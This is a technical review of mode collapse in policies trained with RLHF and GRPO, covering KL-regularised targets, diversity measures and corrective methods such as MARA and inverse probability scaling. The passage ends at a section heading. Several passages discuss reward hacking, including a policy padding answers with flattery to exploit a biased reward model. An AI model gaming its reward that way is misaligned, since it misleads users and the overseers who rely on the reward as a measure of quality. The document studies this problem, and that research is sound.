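# Mode collapse in policies trained against reward models, and methods for correcting reward bias

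## How a reward model trains a policy, and how diversity is measured

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of output even though many acceptable kinds exist. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five separate requests for a joke about coffee, which all return the same pun about a coffee that got mugged. Before its last stages of training, the same model would have produced a range of jokes. Image generators with mode collapse may, for example, repeat the same face or produce a glossy finish whatever the prompt asks for.

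Mode collapse often occurs after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and a network called the reward model learns from their choices to score any output. The generative model is then trained to produce outputs that score well. This model is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

### From comparisons to a score

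Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, go through the procedure with the prompt "Please suggest a drink." The model offers two answers, coffee and tea, and a human labeller picks one. To turn a pile of such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Each output has a score r, and the chance that a labeller prefers A to B is

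P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If coffee scores 2 and tea scores 1, the formula gives coffee a 73% chance of winning, which means labellers prefer it by roughly three to one. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 2 therefore doesn't show on its own that an option is good.

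Training adjusts the network so that its scores fit the recorded choices, by making the total loss over all pairs small. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the drinks example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller took coffee and 1.31 if the labeller took tea. Because the model assumes a single underlying strength per output, it cannot distinguish a lasting disagreement between two groups of labellers from noise.

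The reward model is usually a converted language model, which computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token (a word or a piece of one) in the prompt and answer. In the standard construction, which Lambert describes, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the answer, using learned weights. The reward therefore depends on the answer only through that one vector.

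Reward models for images often start from CLIP, a network with one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder maps its input to a vector, called an embedding, in a shared space. The score is the cosine similarity of the image's and the text's embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Human Preference Score* (2023) adapted CLIP to human preferences using a dataset that paired each prompt with two to four generated images and recorded which one a user preferred. Training pulled the embeddings of the prompt and the preferred image together and pushed those of the rejected images away. The published score is the cosine times 100. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) fine-tuned a larger CLIP on a new set of human choices, adjusting the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder. HPS-v2.1, a reward model common in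 recent image work, is part of the same series and also scores images by cosine similarity.

When a model that scores the similarity between an image and a prompt is tuned on human choices, its score measures more than how well the image fits the prompt. *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a test with mismatched images and prompts. Plain CLIP could give such pairs a score near zero, but PickScore and Denscore, two preference-tuned models with the same structure, still scored them fairly high. Part of their score came from visual qualities unrelated to the text, such as aesthetics. People do care how an image looks, so this is not an error in itself, but it means that a certain look can earn reward on any prompt.

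### The objective and its target distribution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious thing to do is to maximise the average score. Taken literally, this leads to a policy that puts out only the highest-scoring answer, and it also rewards any flaw in the reward model that the policy happens to find. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts:

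average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over outputs y that the policy generates, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the policy and the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used β = 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

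For any given reward, reference model and β, one can work out which distribution would maximise this objective exactly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each output as a free variable, with the one constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

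r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and exponentiating gives the target distribution:

target(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In words: start from the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescale.

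In the drinks example, coffee has a reward of 2, tea has a reward of 1, and β is 1. If the reference model outputs tea 80% of the time, the weights are 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 for coffee and 0.8 × e ≈ 2.17 for tea, so coffee's probability under the target is about 40%. That is double its probability under the reference model but still lower than tea's, even though coffee has the higher reward.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a proof that the objective, average reward minus the penalty, equals −β × KL(policy ‖ target) plus β log Z. The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the policy and the target. If the target is narrow, a policy that reaches it will be narrow too, even with an accurate reward. Real training uses a finite number of samples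 and may stop short of the target or go wrong before reaching it.

### GRPO, and how an image generator becomes a policy

Much of the recent work approaches the objective with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to DeepSeekMath, the Chinese company DeepSeek's language model for mathematics. For each prompt the policy generates a group of outputs and the reward model scores them all. Each output then receives an advantage:

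advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If four outputs have rewards 1, 3, 3 and 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update raises the probability of the output that scored 5, lowers the probability of the one that scored 1, and gets no signal from the other two. A limit on how far the probabilities can shift keeps each update small, and a KL penalty usually keeps the policy near the reference model.

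Adding the same amount to all four rewards does not change their advantages. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) conclude in *CANDOR* that a reward matters only through how it compares outputs for the same prompt. If all the outputs in a group score the same, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however good or bad the outputs are. Lee, Kim and Choi also note that Flow-GRPO, the image version of the method, in practice divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, which changes the size of the update but not how the outputs compare.

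Image generators can also be adjusted in this way. Diffusion and flow-matching models start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of denoising steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as a decision. The situation is the prompt, the step number and the half-finished image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward arrives only when the picture is complete. A flow model's steps are deterministic once the initial noise is fixed, which leaves nothing to explore and no easily computed probabilities to raise or lower. *Flow-GRPO* therefore adds fresh noise at every step, with a correction that preserves the overall distribution of images at each noise level. Each step then becomes a draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to compute, and the KL penalty reduces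 to a scaled squared distance between the predictions of the policy and those of the reference model. To save computing time, the method uses 10 steps in training and 40 to generate the final images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that have since built on this approach, for video, speech and 3D models as well as still images.

### What counts as mode collapse

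A definition of mode collapse must not count a policy that always answers "56" when asked for seven times eight, because that policy has simply learned the answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) gives a definition that meets this requirement. It excludes wrong solutions and those with invalid reasoning, groups the rest by core strategy, and examines how the policy distributes probability over those strategies. Mode collapse occurs when training substantially reduces the effective number of strategies and suppresses some that the policy previously had a real chance of using. The paper studies mathematics with an automatic answer checker, but the idea also applies to learned reward models.

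The effective number is the exponential of the distribution's entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. Four equally likely strategies give an effective number of 4. If one of them takes 97% of the probability and the others keep 1% each, the number falls to about 1.2, although all four remain possible. Moving probability from wrong solutions to right ones doesn't change the number, nor does settling on one way of wording a given strategy. Outside mathematics, someone has to decide which outputs are acceptable and which of those are of the same kind, and whether a policy is judged to have collapsed can depend on those decisions.

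Whether a policy counts as collapsed can also depend on what it is compared with. Yu and colleagues compare the policy with itself before training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses the distribution that the model ought to reproduce, and defines collapse as outputs that resemble one another more than samples from that distribution do. By this standard, some models are too diverse.

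Training logs rarely include a more elaborate measure of diversity than token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. A fall in token entropy is often taken as a sign of collapse, but it also falls when a policy stops making errors or adopts a standard phrasing, and it can stay high when a policy words the same idea in many ways. Yu and colleagues trained language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six training objectives, and token entropy was higher on failed solutions than on successful ones at all 12 endpoints they display. One objective drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the two models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. That result comes from a single run per objective and measures accuracy, not how many strategies the models kept. When Yu and colleagues counted strategies separately, every trained model that they could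 assess had lost some.

The term "entropy collapse" usually means that a policy stops exploring too soon, which is a different problem from mode collapse. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats falling entropy as expected when a policy grows rightly confident, and diagnoses a collapse only when a sustained fall coincides with a plateau in reward.

Reward hacking is a rise in the trained score without a matching rise in the quality that the score stands for. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of training failures, identifies it by the reward and a separate, held-out measure of quality moving in opposite directions. Mode collapse can occur without this divergence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output of a collapsed policy may be excellent, so no metric applied to one output at a time will detect the problem. A policy can also hack the reward without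 losing much variety, for example by padding its answers on every subject with flattery. Researchers in the field use the term more loosely. Liu and colleagues count a loss of visual diversity as reward hacking, and so do Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*.

### Measuring diversity

Within-prompt diversity is how much a model's outputs differ when the same prompt is run repeatedly, and across-prompt diversity is how much they differ when the prompts ask for different things. A model can have a lot of one and little of the other. An image generator that produces one fixed portrait for each profession has plenty of diversity across prompts but none within them. Another might produce sixteen different nurses for "a nurse" but use the same glossy style when asked for a charcoal sketch, a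 Polaroid and an oil painting.

Kirk and colleagues measured within-prompt and across-prompt diversity in language models, using 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. For within-prompt diversity, they computed the diversity of each prompt's 16 outputs and averaged over the prompts. For across-prompt diversity, they took the first output for every prompt and computed the diversity of that set. Compared with training on demonstrations alone, RLHF substantially reduced within-prompt diversity. It reduced across-prompt diversity less, and only on some metrics. The models date from 2023, but both formulas are still in use.

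A common measure of diversity is the mean pairwise embedding distance. An encoder turns each output into an embedding, and the diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Suppose three of four outputs are near-copies of the mugging joke and the fourth is about a latte in therapy. Of the six pairs, the three among the copies have a similarity of 0.9 and the three that include the latte have 0.3, so the average is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4. With two mugging jokes and two latte jokes, two pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and four have 0.3, so the average and the diversity are both 0.5. Four jokes on four different themes, with every pair at 0.5, also have a diversity of 0.5. The measure therefore does not show how many kinds of output there are, and it can detect only differences that the encoder represents.

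A single number for a model's diversity would hide differences between measures, training stages and tasks. Kirk and colleagues also counted distinct word sequences, with a correction for length, and used a language model to check how often outputs contradict or entail one another. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates diversity in next-token predictions from diversity in finished outputs, and finds that training stages affect the two differently. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes within-prompt counts of distinct word sequences for a base model and its instruction-tuned descendant. Between the two models, the figure fell from 1.09 to 0.72 on XSum, a news summarisation task, barely changed on the user requests in WildBench (1.06 to 1.05), and rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on the Alpaca instructions.

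### Where the cause may lie

Researchers attribute mode collapse to three different parts of the training procedure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the objective, whose target distribution is already concentrated under common settings. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the human labels, because annotators favour familiar text and a reward model that learned their choices perfectly would reproduce that preference. Chen and colleagues attribute it to reward bias, a systematic gap between the reward model's score and what people would prefer, tied to some feature of the output such as a glossy finish. These explanations are compatible, and all three causes may contribute to collapse in the same policy.

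## When the reward is accurate and the policy still collapses

A policy can lose most of its variety while training on a reward model that has no bias. Suppose a user asks for a name for a grey cat and only three answers are possible. People like Smokey and Pewter equally, and the reward model gives both 1.0. They like Shadow a little less, and it gets 0.9. The reference model answers Smokey 60% of the time, Pewter 10% and Shadow 30%.

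Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy never offers Shadow, even though nearly half of labellers would pick it over Smokey. The reward gap between the two names is 0.1, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 52.5% of labellers prefer Smokey. With the penalty, Shadow's share depends on β. At β = 0.1, the target distribution gives Smokey about 74%, Pewter 12% and Shadow 14%. At β = 0.01, it gives Smokey 86% and Pewter 14%, and Shadow's share falls to about 2 in 100,000.

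### Small gaps and ties

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives what happens to Shadow and to Pewter from a single formula. Dividing the target probability of one output by that of another cancels the rescaling constant Z, and taking logarithms leaves

log(target(y₁) / target(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, only the last term remains, and the odds favoring the higher-reward output grow exponentially with the gap in reward. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, by more than 10⁴³.

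If two outputs have the same reward, the last term is zero and β doesn't affect their relative odds. The odds of Smokey to Pewter are 6 to 1 under the reference model, so they are also 6 to 1 in the target at every β. Ties like this are common in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1. Lowering β, which developers sometimes do to give the policy more freedom, doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

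"Collapse" fits Shadow's case better than Pewter's, because Shadow was a regular answer and disappears, while Pewter rises from 10% to 14%. The effective number of names falls from 2.5 under the reference model to 2.1 at β = 0.1 and 1.5 at β = 0.01, entirely because Shadow is lost. A tie only preserves any imbalance already in the reference model. This doesn't reduce diversity, but it is a problem if the aim is to cover all the good answers.

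When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the formula gives the β at which two answers are equally likely. For Pewter and Shadow, this is β ≈ 0.091. Above that value the policy favors Shadow, which has the higher reference probability, and below it the policy favors Pewter, which has the higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues tested such a prediction in a toy problem with 100 options, two of which had high rewards (0.75 and 1.0). The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

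*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same target distribution to argue the opposite. It proves that KL and entropy penalties "prevent mode collapse", in the sense that every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. This is true of Shadow even at β = 0.001, but its probability there is around 10⁻⁴⁴, so in practice it would never appear in samples from the policy.

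### Reversing the KL penalty

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages over the policy's outputs. The forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), averages over the reference model's outputs and is large when the policy gives very low probability to outputs the reference model often produces. Textbooks call the reverse version "mode seeking" and the forward version "mass covering", so the forward version looks like an obvious cure for collapse.

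GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from a different situation, in which the fitted distribution is too simple for its target. A single bell curve cannot match two separate peaks, so it has to settle on one of them or spread over both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, and what matters then is where the objective has its maximum. With a forward KL penalty, the maximum is at

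target(y) = β × π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. (This form assumes that at least one of the highest-scoring outputs has some probability under the reference model.) For the cat names the result is 72%, 12% and 16% at β = 0.1, and 83%, 14% and 3% at β = 0.01. Shadow does much better than before, because its lower reward now enters through a division instead of an exponential. Smokey and Pewter have the same denominator, so their odds are still 6 to 1. Xiao and colleagues reached a broader version of this conclusion in 2024: replacing the KL divergence with another member of the family of f-divergences, which includes both directions of KL, does not stop the reference model's imbalance from passing into the policy.

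The gradient of the forward penalty also does not, in general, push the policy towards any fixed distribution, whereas minimising a forward KL would. The penalty adds nothing for outputs that the reference model never produces, so if one of those scores higher than everything the reference model can produce, the optimal policy may move probability onto it. Some developers may have used this penalty unintentionally, since GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in practice have estimated the forward KL.

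### Collapse that the target does not explain

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues found more collapse than their formula predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Because both numbers earn the same reward, the target keeps their original odds. Yet across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number. That number was usually, but not always, 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The target does not explain why the policy dropped either number, especially when it dropped the more likely one.

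The remaining explanation is probably the path that training takes. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a policy that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. It proves that without a KL penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, converge on a single good option. Once chance has reinforced one good option, its probability rises at the expense of the others, so it is sampled and reinforced more often. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE ends with the good options in their original proportions, as the target distribution requires.

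Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the feedback with an equation. They consider a policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling gives the probabilities. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, then

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

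where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, here the reward minus the policy's average reward. The average for the cat names is 0.97, so Smokey and Pewter both have an advantage of 0.03. Multiplied by their probabilities, this gives 0.018 for Smokey and 0.003 for Pewter. Smokey gets six times the push for being equally good, simply because the policy produces it more often, and as it pulls ahead the imbalance grows.

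Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, even with equal rewards and whatever the regularisation, but their equation supports a narrower claim. Smokey and Pewter have a positive advantage only because Shadow lowers the average. If the policy produced only Smokey and Pewter, both advantages would be zero and the odds would stop changing. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and once Smokey has more than its share of the target, the penalty pushes its probability back down. The argument therefore applies in full to training with no penalty or one too weak to matter, which may describe much real training, including the runs that produced only 1s.

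*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an earlier essay by Turner and Einhorn, makes a related criticism of how policy-gradient methods compute the advantage. It imagines a model that completes a sentence with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. PPO, a standard training algorithm, compares each reward with a running estimate of how well the policy usually does. Every "party" lowers that estimate, so the next "wedding" exceeds it and is reinforced again, and this can continue indefinitely. Turner and Einhorn propose comparing the reward with an estimate for the particular word chosen, so that reinforcement stops once the estimate is accurate. In the simplest setting, this adds each answer's reward to its starting logit, which for the cat names gives 62%, 10% and 28%, the same as the standard target at β = 1.

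They tested the change on a tiny network playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own past moves. PPO immediately settled on the best strategy, while the altered method kept mixing its moves but gave inconsistent results and perhaps drifted towards choosing at random. One commenter blamed the original problem on the running estimate's fixed learning rate, a standard textbook point, and not on the definition of the advantage. Turner later wrote that new evidence had led him to think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

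### Preference matching

If the target is the problem, one remedy is to decide which distribution the policy ought to have and work backwards to an objective that produces it. In 2024 Xiao and colleagues chose the distribution of preferences that the reward model itself implies:

target(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all outputs).

The policy then no longer depends on the reference probabilities, and it chooses between any two outputs in the same proportions as the labellers would. Smokey and Pewter get 34.4% each and Shadow gets 31.2%, so the odds between Smokey and Shadow are 52.5 to 47.5.

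To find the objective, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function R(π(y)) to the reward and look for the R that puts the maximum in the right place. As in the derivation of the standard target, setting the derivative to zero with a multiplier λ gives

r + R(π) + π R′(π) + λ = 0.

At the desired distribution, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more leaves the equation π R″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0. Its first two terms are the second derivative of πR, so integrating twice gives

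R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants don't affect the maximum, because C₂/π averages to a fixed number. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. Entropy bonuses are an old idea in reinforcement learning, but developers normally tune their weight. Here the weight has to be exactly 1, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the size of a reward gap a definite meaning.

The formula failed badly when Xiao and colleagues first applied it to text. Perplexity measures how unlikely the tokens of a text are on average, and fluent text usually scores low. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, reached a perplexity of 2,344 under preference matching, against about 7 under standard RLHF. The figures for Llama-2-7B were 7.15 and 5.48. The likely cause is the number of possible outputs. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and almost all sequences of them are nonsense. Suppose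 the cat question also has a million nonsensical answers, each with a reward of −5. Each would have less than 0.3% of Smokey's probability, but together they would make up 99.9% of the policy's output. The reference model had kept the probability of such answers low, but the new objective no longer includes it.

Xiao and colleagues fix this by dividing the outputs into meaningful and meaningless ones. Meaningful outputs keep the regulariser −log π. Meaningless outputs get −log(π/ε) instead, where ε is a very small number. This multiplies the target probability of each meaningless output by ε. With ε at one in a million, the nonsense in the cat example falls to less than 0.1% of the total, and the odds among the real names do not change.

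To evaluate this conditional version, they measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. The conditional version reduced the divergence from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These old models therefore came closer to the reward model's preferences but remained well short of matching them. The experiment assumes the reward model is accurate, so it can't show whether the policies came closer to what people prefer.

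### MARA: a bonus for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards. Their log-odds formula shows when two answers have equal probability in the target: the rarer one needs a reward that is higher by β times the difference in log reference probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, supplies this difference as a bonus. It takes a threshold τ and treats every output that scores at least τ as good. Among the good outputs it picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. The new reward is

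r̄(y) = r(y), if r(y) < τ,

r̄(y) = r(z) + β (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)), if r(y) ≥ τ.

With τ at 0.95 and β at 0.1, Smokey is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0. Pewter's reward becomes 1.0 + 0.1 × log 6, or about 1.18, and Shadow's stays at 0.9. When this reward goes into the formula for the target, the output's own reference probability cancels:

π₀(y) × exp(r̄(y)/β) = π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

Every good answer gets the same weight as the anchor. The target becomes 46% Smokey, 46% Pewter and 8% Shadow.

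Shadow ends up with less than its previous 14%, because part of Pewter's gain comes from Shadow's share. If the threshold were 0.9, Shadow would count as good too, and each name would get a third. MARA ignores reward differences above the threshold and keeps the exponential penalty below it, so the result depends heavily on the threshold. When the scores have no known range, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. They also choose the anchor from the batch, so the method adds only a few lines to an ordinary training program.

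In the experiment with 1s and 2s, the policy in many MARA runs learned to produce the two numbers about equally often, with no loss of correct formatting. In the test closest to ordinary RLHF, GX-Chen and colleagues used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on user requests. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate creative test set, scored them with a different reward model and estimated how many distinct kinds of answer each group of ten contained. RLOO, in the table, is the algorithm they built MARA into, and is related to GRPO.

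| Policy | Training reward | Held-out reward | Distinct kinds in ten | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version did best on held-out reward and on the number of kinds. The standard errors are about 0.1 for held-out reward and 0.25 for the number of kinds, so the reverse version's lead over RLOO in the number of kinds could easily be chance. Embedding diversity fell under every method, and MARA did not restore it. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of kinds, so this was a weak test of whether a method can correct collapse.

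GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on a language model that writes molecules as strings of text. The reward, between 0 and 1, combines a simulated measure of binding to a protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, and each method could evaluate 10,000 molecules. On one of two tasks, MARA found more unique molecules scoring at least 0.8 than REINVENT, a leading method (6,834 against 6,569), but fewer that were mutually dissimilar (59 against 67). On the other task, with a cut-off of 0.85, MARA found 1,235 molecules to REINVENT's 1,098. With the reward-scaling setting doubled for both methods, REINVENT found more on that task, 1,488 to 1,404. MARA seems to be at least as good as REINVENT at finding high-scoring molecules, but did not clearly find more kinds.

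### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues target the feedback loop in which common answers are reinforced more. Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives it. This appears to leave nothing to maximise, because the average of r(y)/p(y) over the policy's outputs is the sum of p(y) × r(y)/p(y), which equals the sum of all the rewards and doesn't depend on the policy.

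The method works because it treats the divisor as a fixed number when it differentiates. Write c(y) for r(y)/p(y) and hold it constant. The gradient with respect to answer i's logit is then pᵢ(cᵢ − average c). Since pᵢcᵢ = rᵢ and the average of c is the sum of the rewards,

push on logit i = rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all rewards).

The push is zero when each answer's probability equals its share of the total reward. This point is stable because the pushes are the same as those from maximising the sum of r(y) log p(y), which fits the policy to data containing each answer in proportion to its reward. The rewards of the three cat names add up to 2.9. At the start, the push is 1.0 − 0.6 × 2.9 = −0.74 for Smokey, +0.71 for Pewter and +0.03 for Shadow. Training ends with Smokey and Pewter at 34.5% each and Shadow at 31.0%.

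This is almost the same as preference matching, but only because the rewards are close together. An answer with a reward of 3 would be 3 times as likely as one with a reward of 1 under inverse probability scaling, and 7.4 times as likely under preference matching. Inverse probability scaling also depends on where zero lies. Subtracting 0.9 from every score turns the target into 50%, 50% and 0%, while adding 10 makes it almost uniform. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and they can be negative, which the theorem does not allow. Anyone using the method with a learned reward model would have to choose a zero point, and that choice would largely determine how diverse the policy became.

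Sinha and colleagues estimate an answer's probability from how often it occurs in a GRPO group. Suppose a group of 16 contains 10 Smokeys, 5 Shadows and 1 Pewter. Dividing each answer's reward by its frequency gives 1.6, 2.88 and 16. A single rare answer could dominate the update, so they set a minimum divisor, ε. With ε = 0.2, Pewter's reward is 5. The usual GRPO calculation then gives Pewter a large positive advantage, Shadow a smaller one and Smokey a negative one.

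The main test was HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, all of which are known. In one type, the policy must find every causal diagram that fits some data. The score is the share of the valid solutions that the trained policy produces. FlowRL, the other method in the comparison, also trains the policy toward a reward-proportional distribution.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
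|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These differences are large, and the averages come from five random seeds, but the size of the gain depends on the settings. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and ε on the causal puzzles, and 43.9% was the best result. Groups of four scored only 17.6%, little better than GRPO. Their score was the same for all three values of ε because any answer that occurs in a group of four has a frequency of at least 0.25, so none of the floors applied.

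A smaller experiment shows the feedback loop directly. On a grid, 35 routes lead to one goal and 7 to another, and both goals give the same reward. A policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but later stopped reaching the one with fewer routes, even with an entropy bonus. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept reaching both about equally often, although it used only a few of the routes to each.

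Sinha and colleagues also report big gains on the two molecule tasks. On the stricter one, their method found 1,478 molecules scoring above 0.8, while REINVENT found about one in 5,000 evaluations. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' tests of the same task, REINVENT found its first hundred in about 1,430 evaluations. The two set-ups must differ in some important way, and beating a baseline that finds almost nothing is little evidence of how the new method would do against a working one.

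### Which target is desirable

For the cat names, the corrections move Pewter from 12% to between 34% and 46%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the policy is for. A chemist looking for drug candidates wants all the good molecules and gains nothing from seeing the most familiar one again, which favours MARA's equal shares. Xiao and colleagues instead describe a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Equal shares would hide this, and so would a policy that always names the favourite. Xiao and colleagues ask for preference matching only on questions with no single correct answer.

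The standard target can also be defended. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) suggests treating the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. If the evidence for Smokey and Pewter is equally strong, the odds between them should stay the same as in the prior. On this view, a sensible update keeps the 6 to 1 ratio, and anyone who wants a different ratio should change the prior.

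Spreading probability more evenly also causes problems when some answers are bad. One reader of Turner and Einhorn's essay gave the example of a choice between saving a life, with a reward of +10, and committing a murder, with a reward of −10, where the policy should collapse completely onto saving the life. Inverse probability scaling has a milder form of this problem. If the cat question had a thousand mediocre answers with a reward of 0.1 each, together they would take 97% of the probability. HypoSpace avoids this because its answers are either valid or not, but a learned reward model gives partial credit to nearly every answer.

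So far the reward has been accurate. When it isn't, the reference model's imbalance is useful. Suppose the reward model also mistakenly gives 1.0 to an answer that names no cat and only flatters the user, and the reference model produces this answer once in 10,000 samples. The last column below shows the probability each target would give this answer if it were added to the other three.

| Target | Smokey | Pewter | Shadow | Flattery, if added |
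|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 74% | 12% | 14% | 0.01% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Forward KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 0.01% |
| Preference matching | 34% | 34% | 31% | 26% |
| MARA, β = 0.1, τ = 0.95 | 46% | 46% | 8% | 31% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 34% | 34% | 31% | 26% |

Both kinds of KL penalty keep the flattery as rare as it was, for the same reason they keep Pewter rare. The corrections promote both neglected good answers and exploits that the reference model rightly made rare, because they have no way to distinguish the two. Adding a KL penalty to inverse probability scaling, as Sinha and colleagues suggest, would reduce the flattery's share and Pewter's. *SAGE*, a 2026 method for training reasoning models, is motivated by the same concern that removing the anchor lets a model exploit flaws in the reward. Instead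 of removing the anchor, it reshapes the reference distribution to encourage neglected lines of reasoning where the model is uncertain.

The comparison reverses when the bias favours something the reference model already does often. Suppose the reward model overrates Shadow by 0.2, giving it a reward of 1.1. Under the standard objective, Shadow's share rises from 14% to 54% at β = 0.1, and to nearly 100% at β = 0.01. Preference matching and inverse probability scaling give it only about 35%. MARA gives it a third, however large the error, provided the threshold stays at 0.95. With a percentile threshold, a large enough error could leave Shadow as the only answer that counts as good, and its share would again be 54%.

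None of these experiments adds a known bias to the reward to see which answers it promotes. The closest test is the held-out reward in GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, which rose under MARA and so shows no sign of extra reward hacking. However, both reward models in that experiment are from the Skywork series and may share some biases.

### The probability of a whole answer

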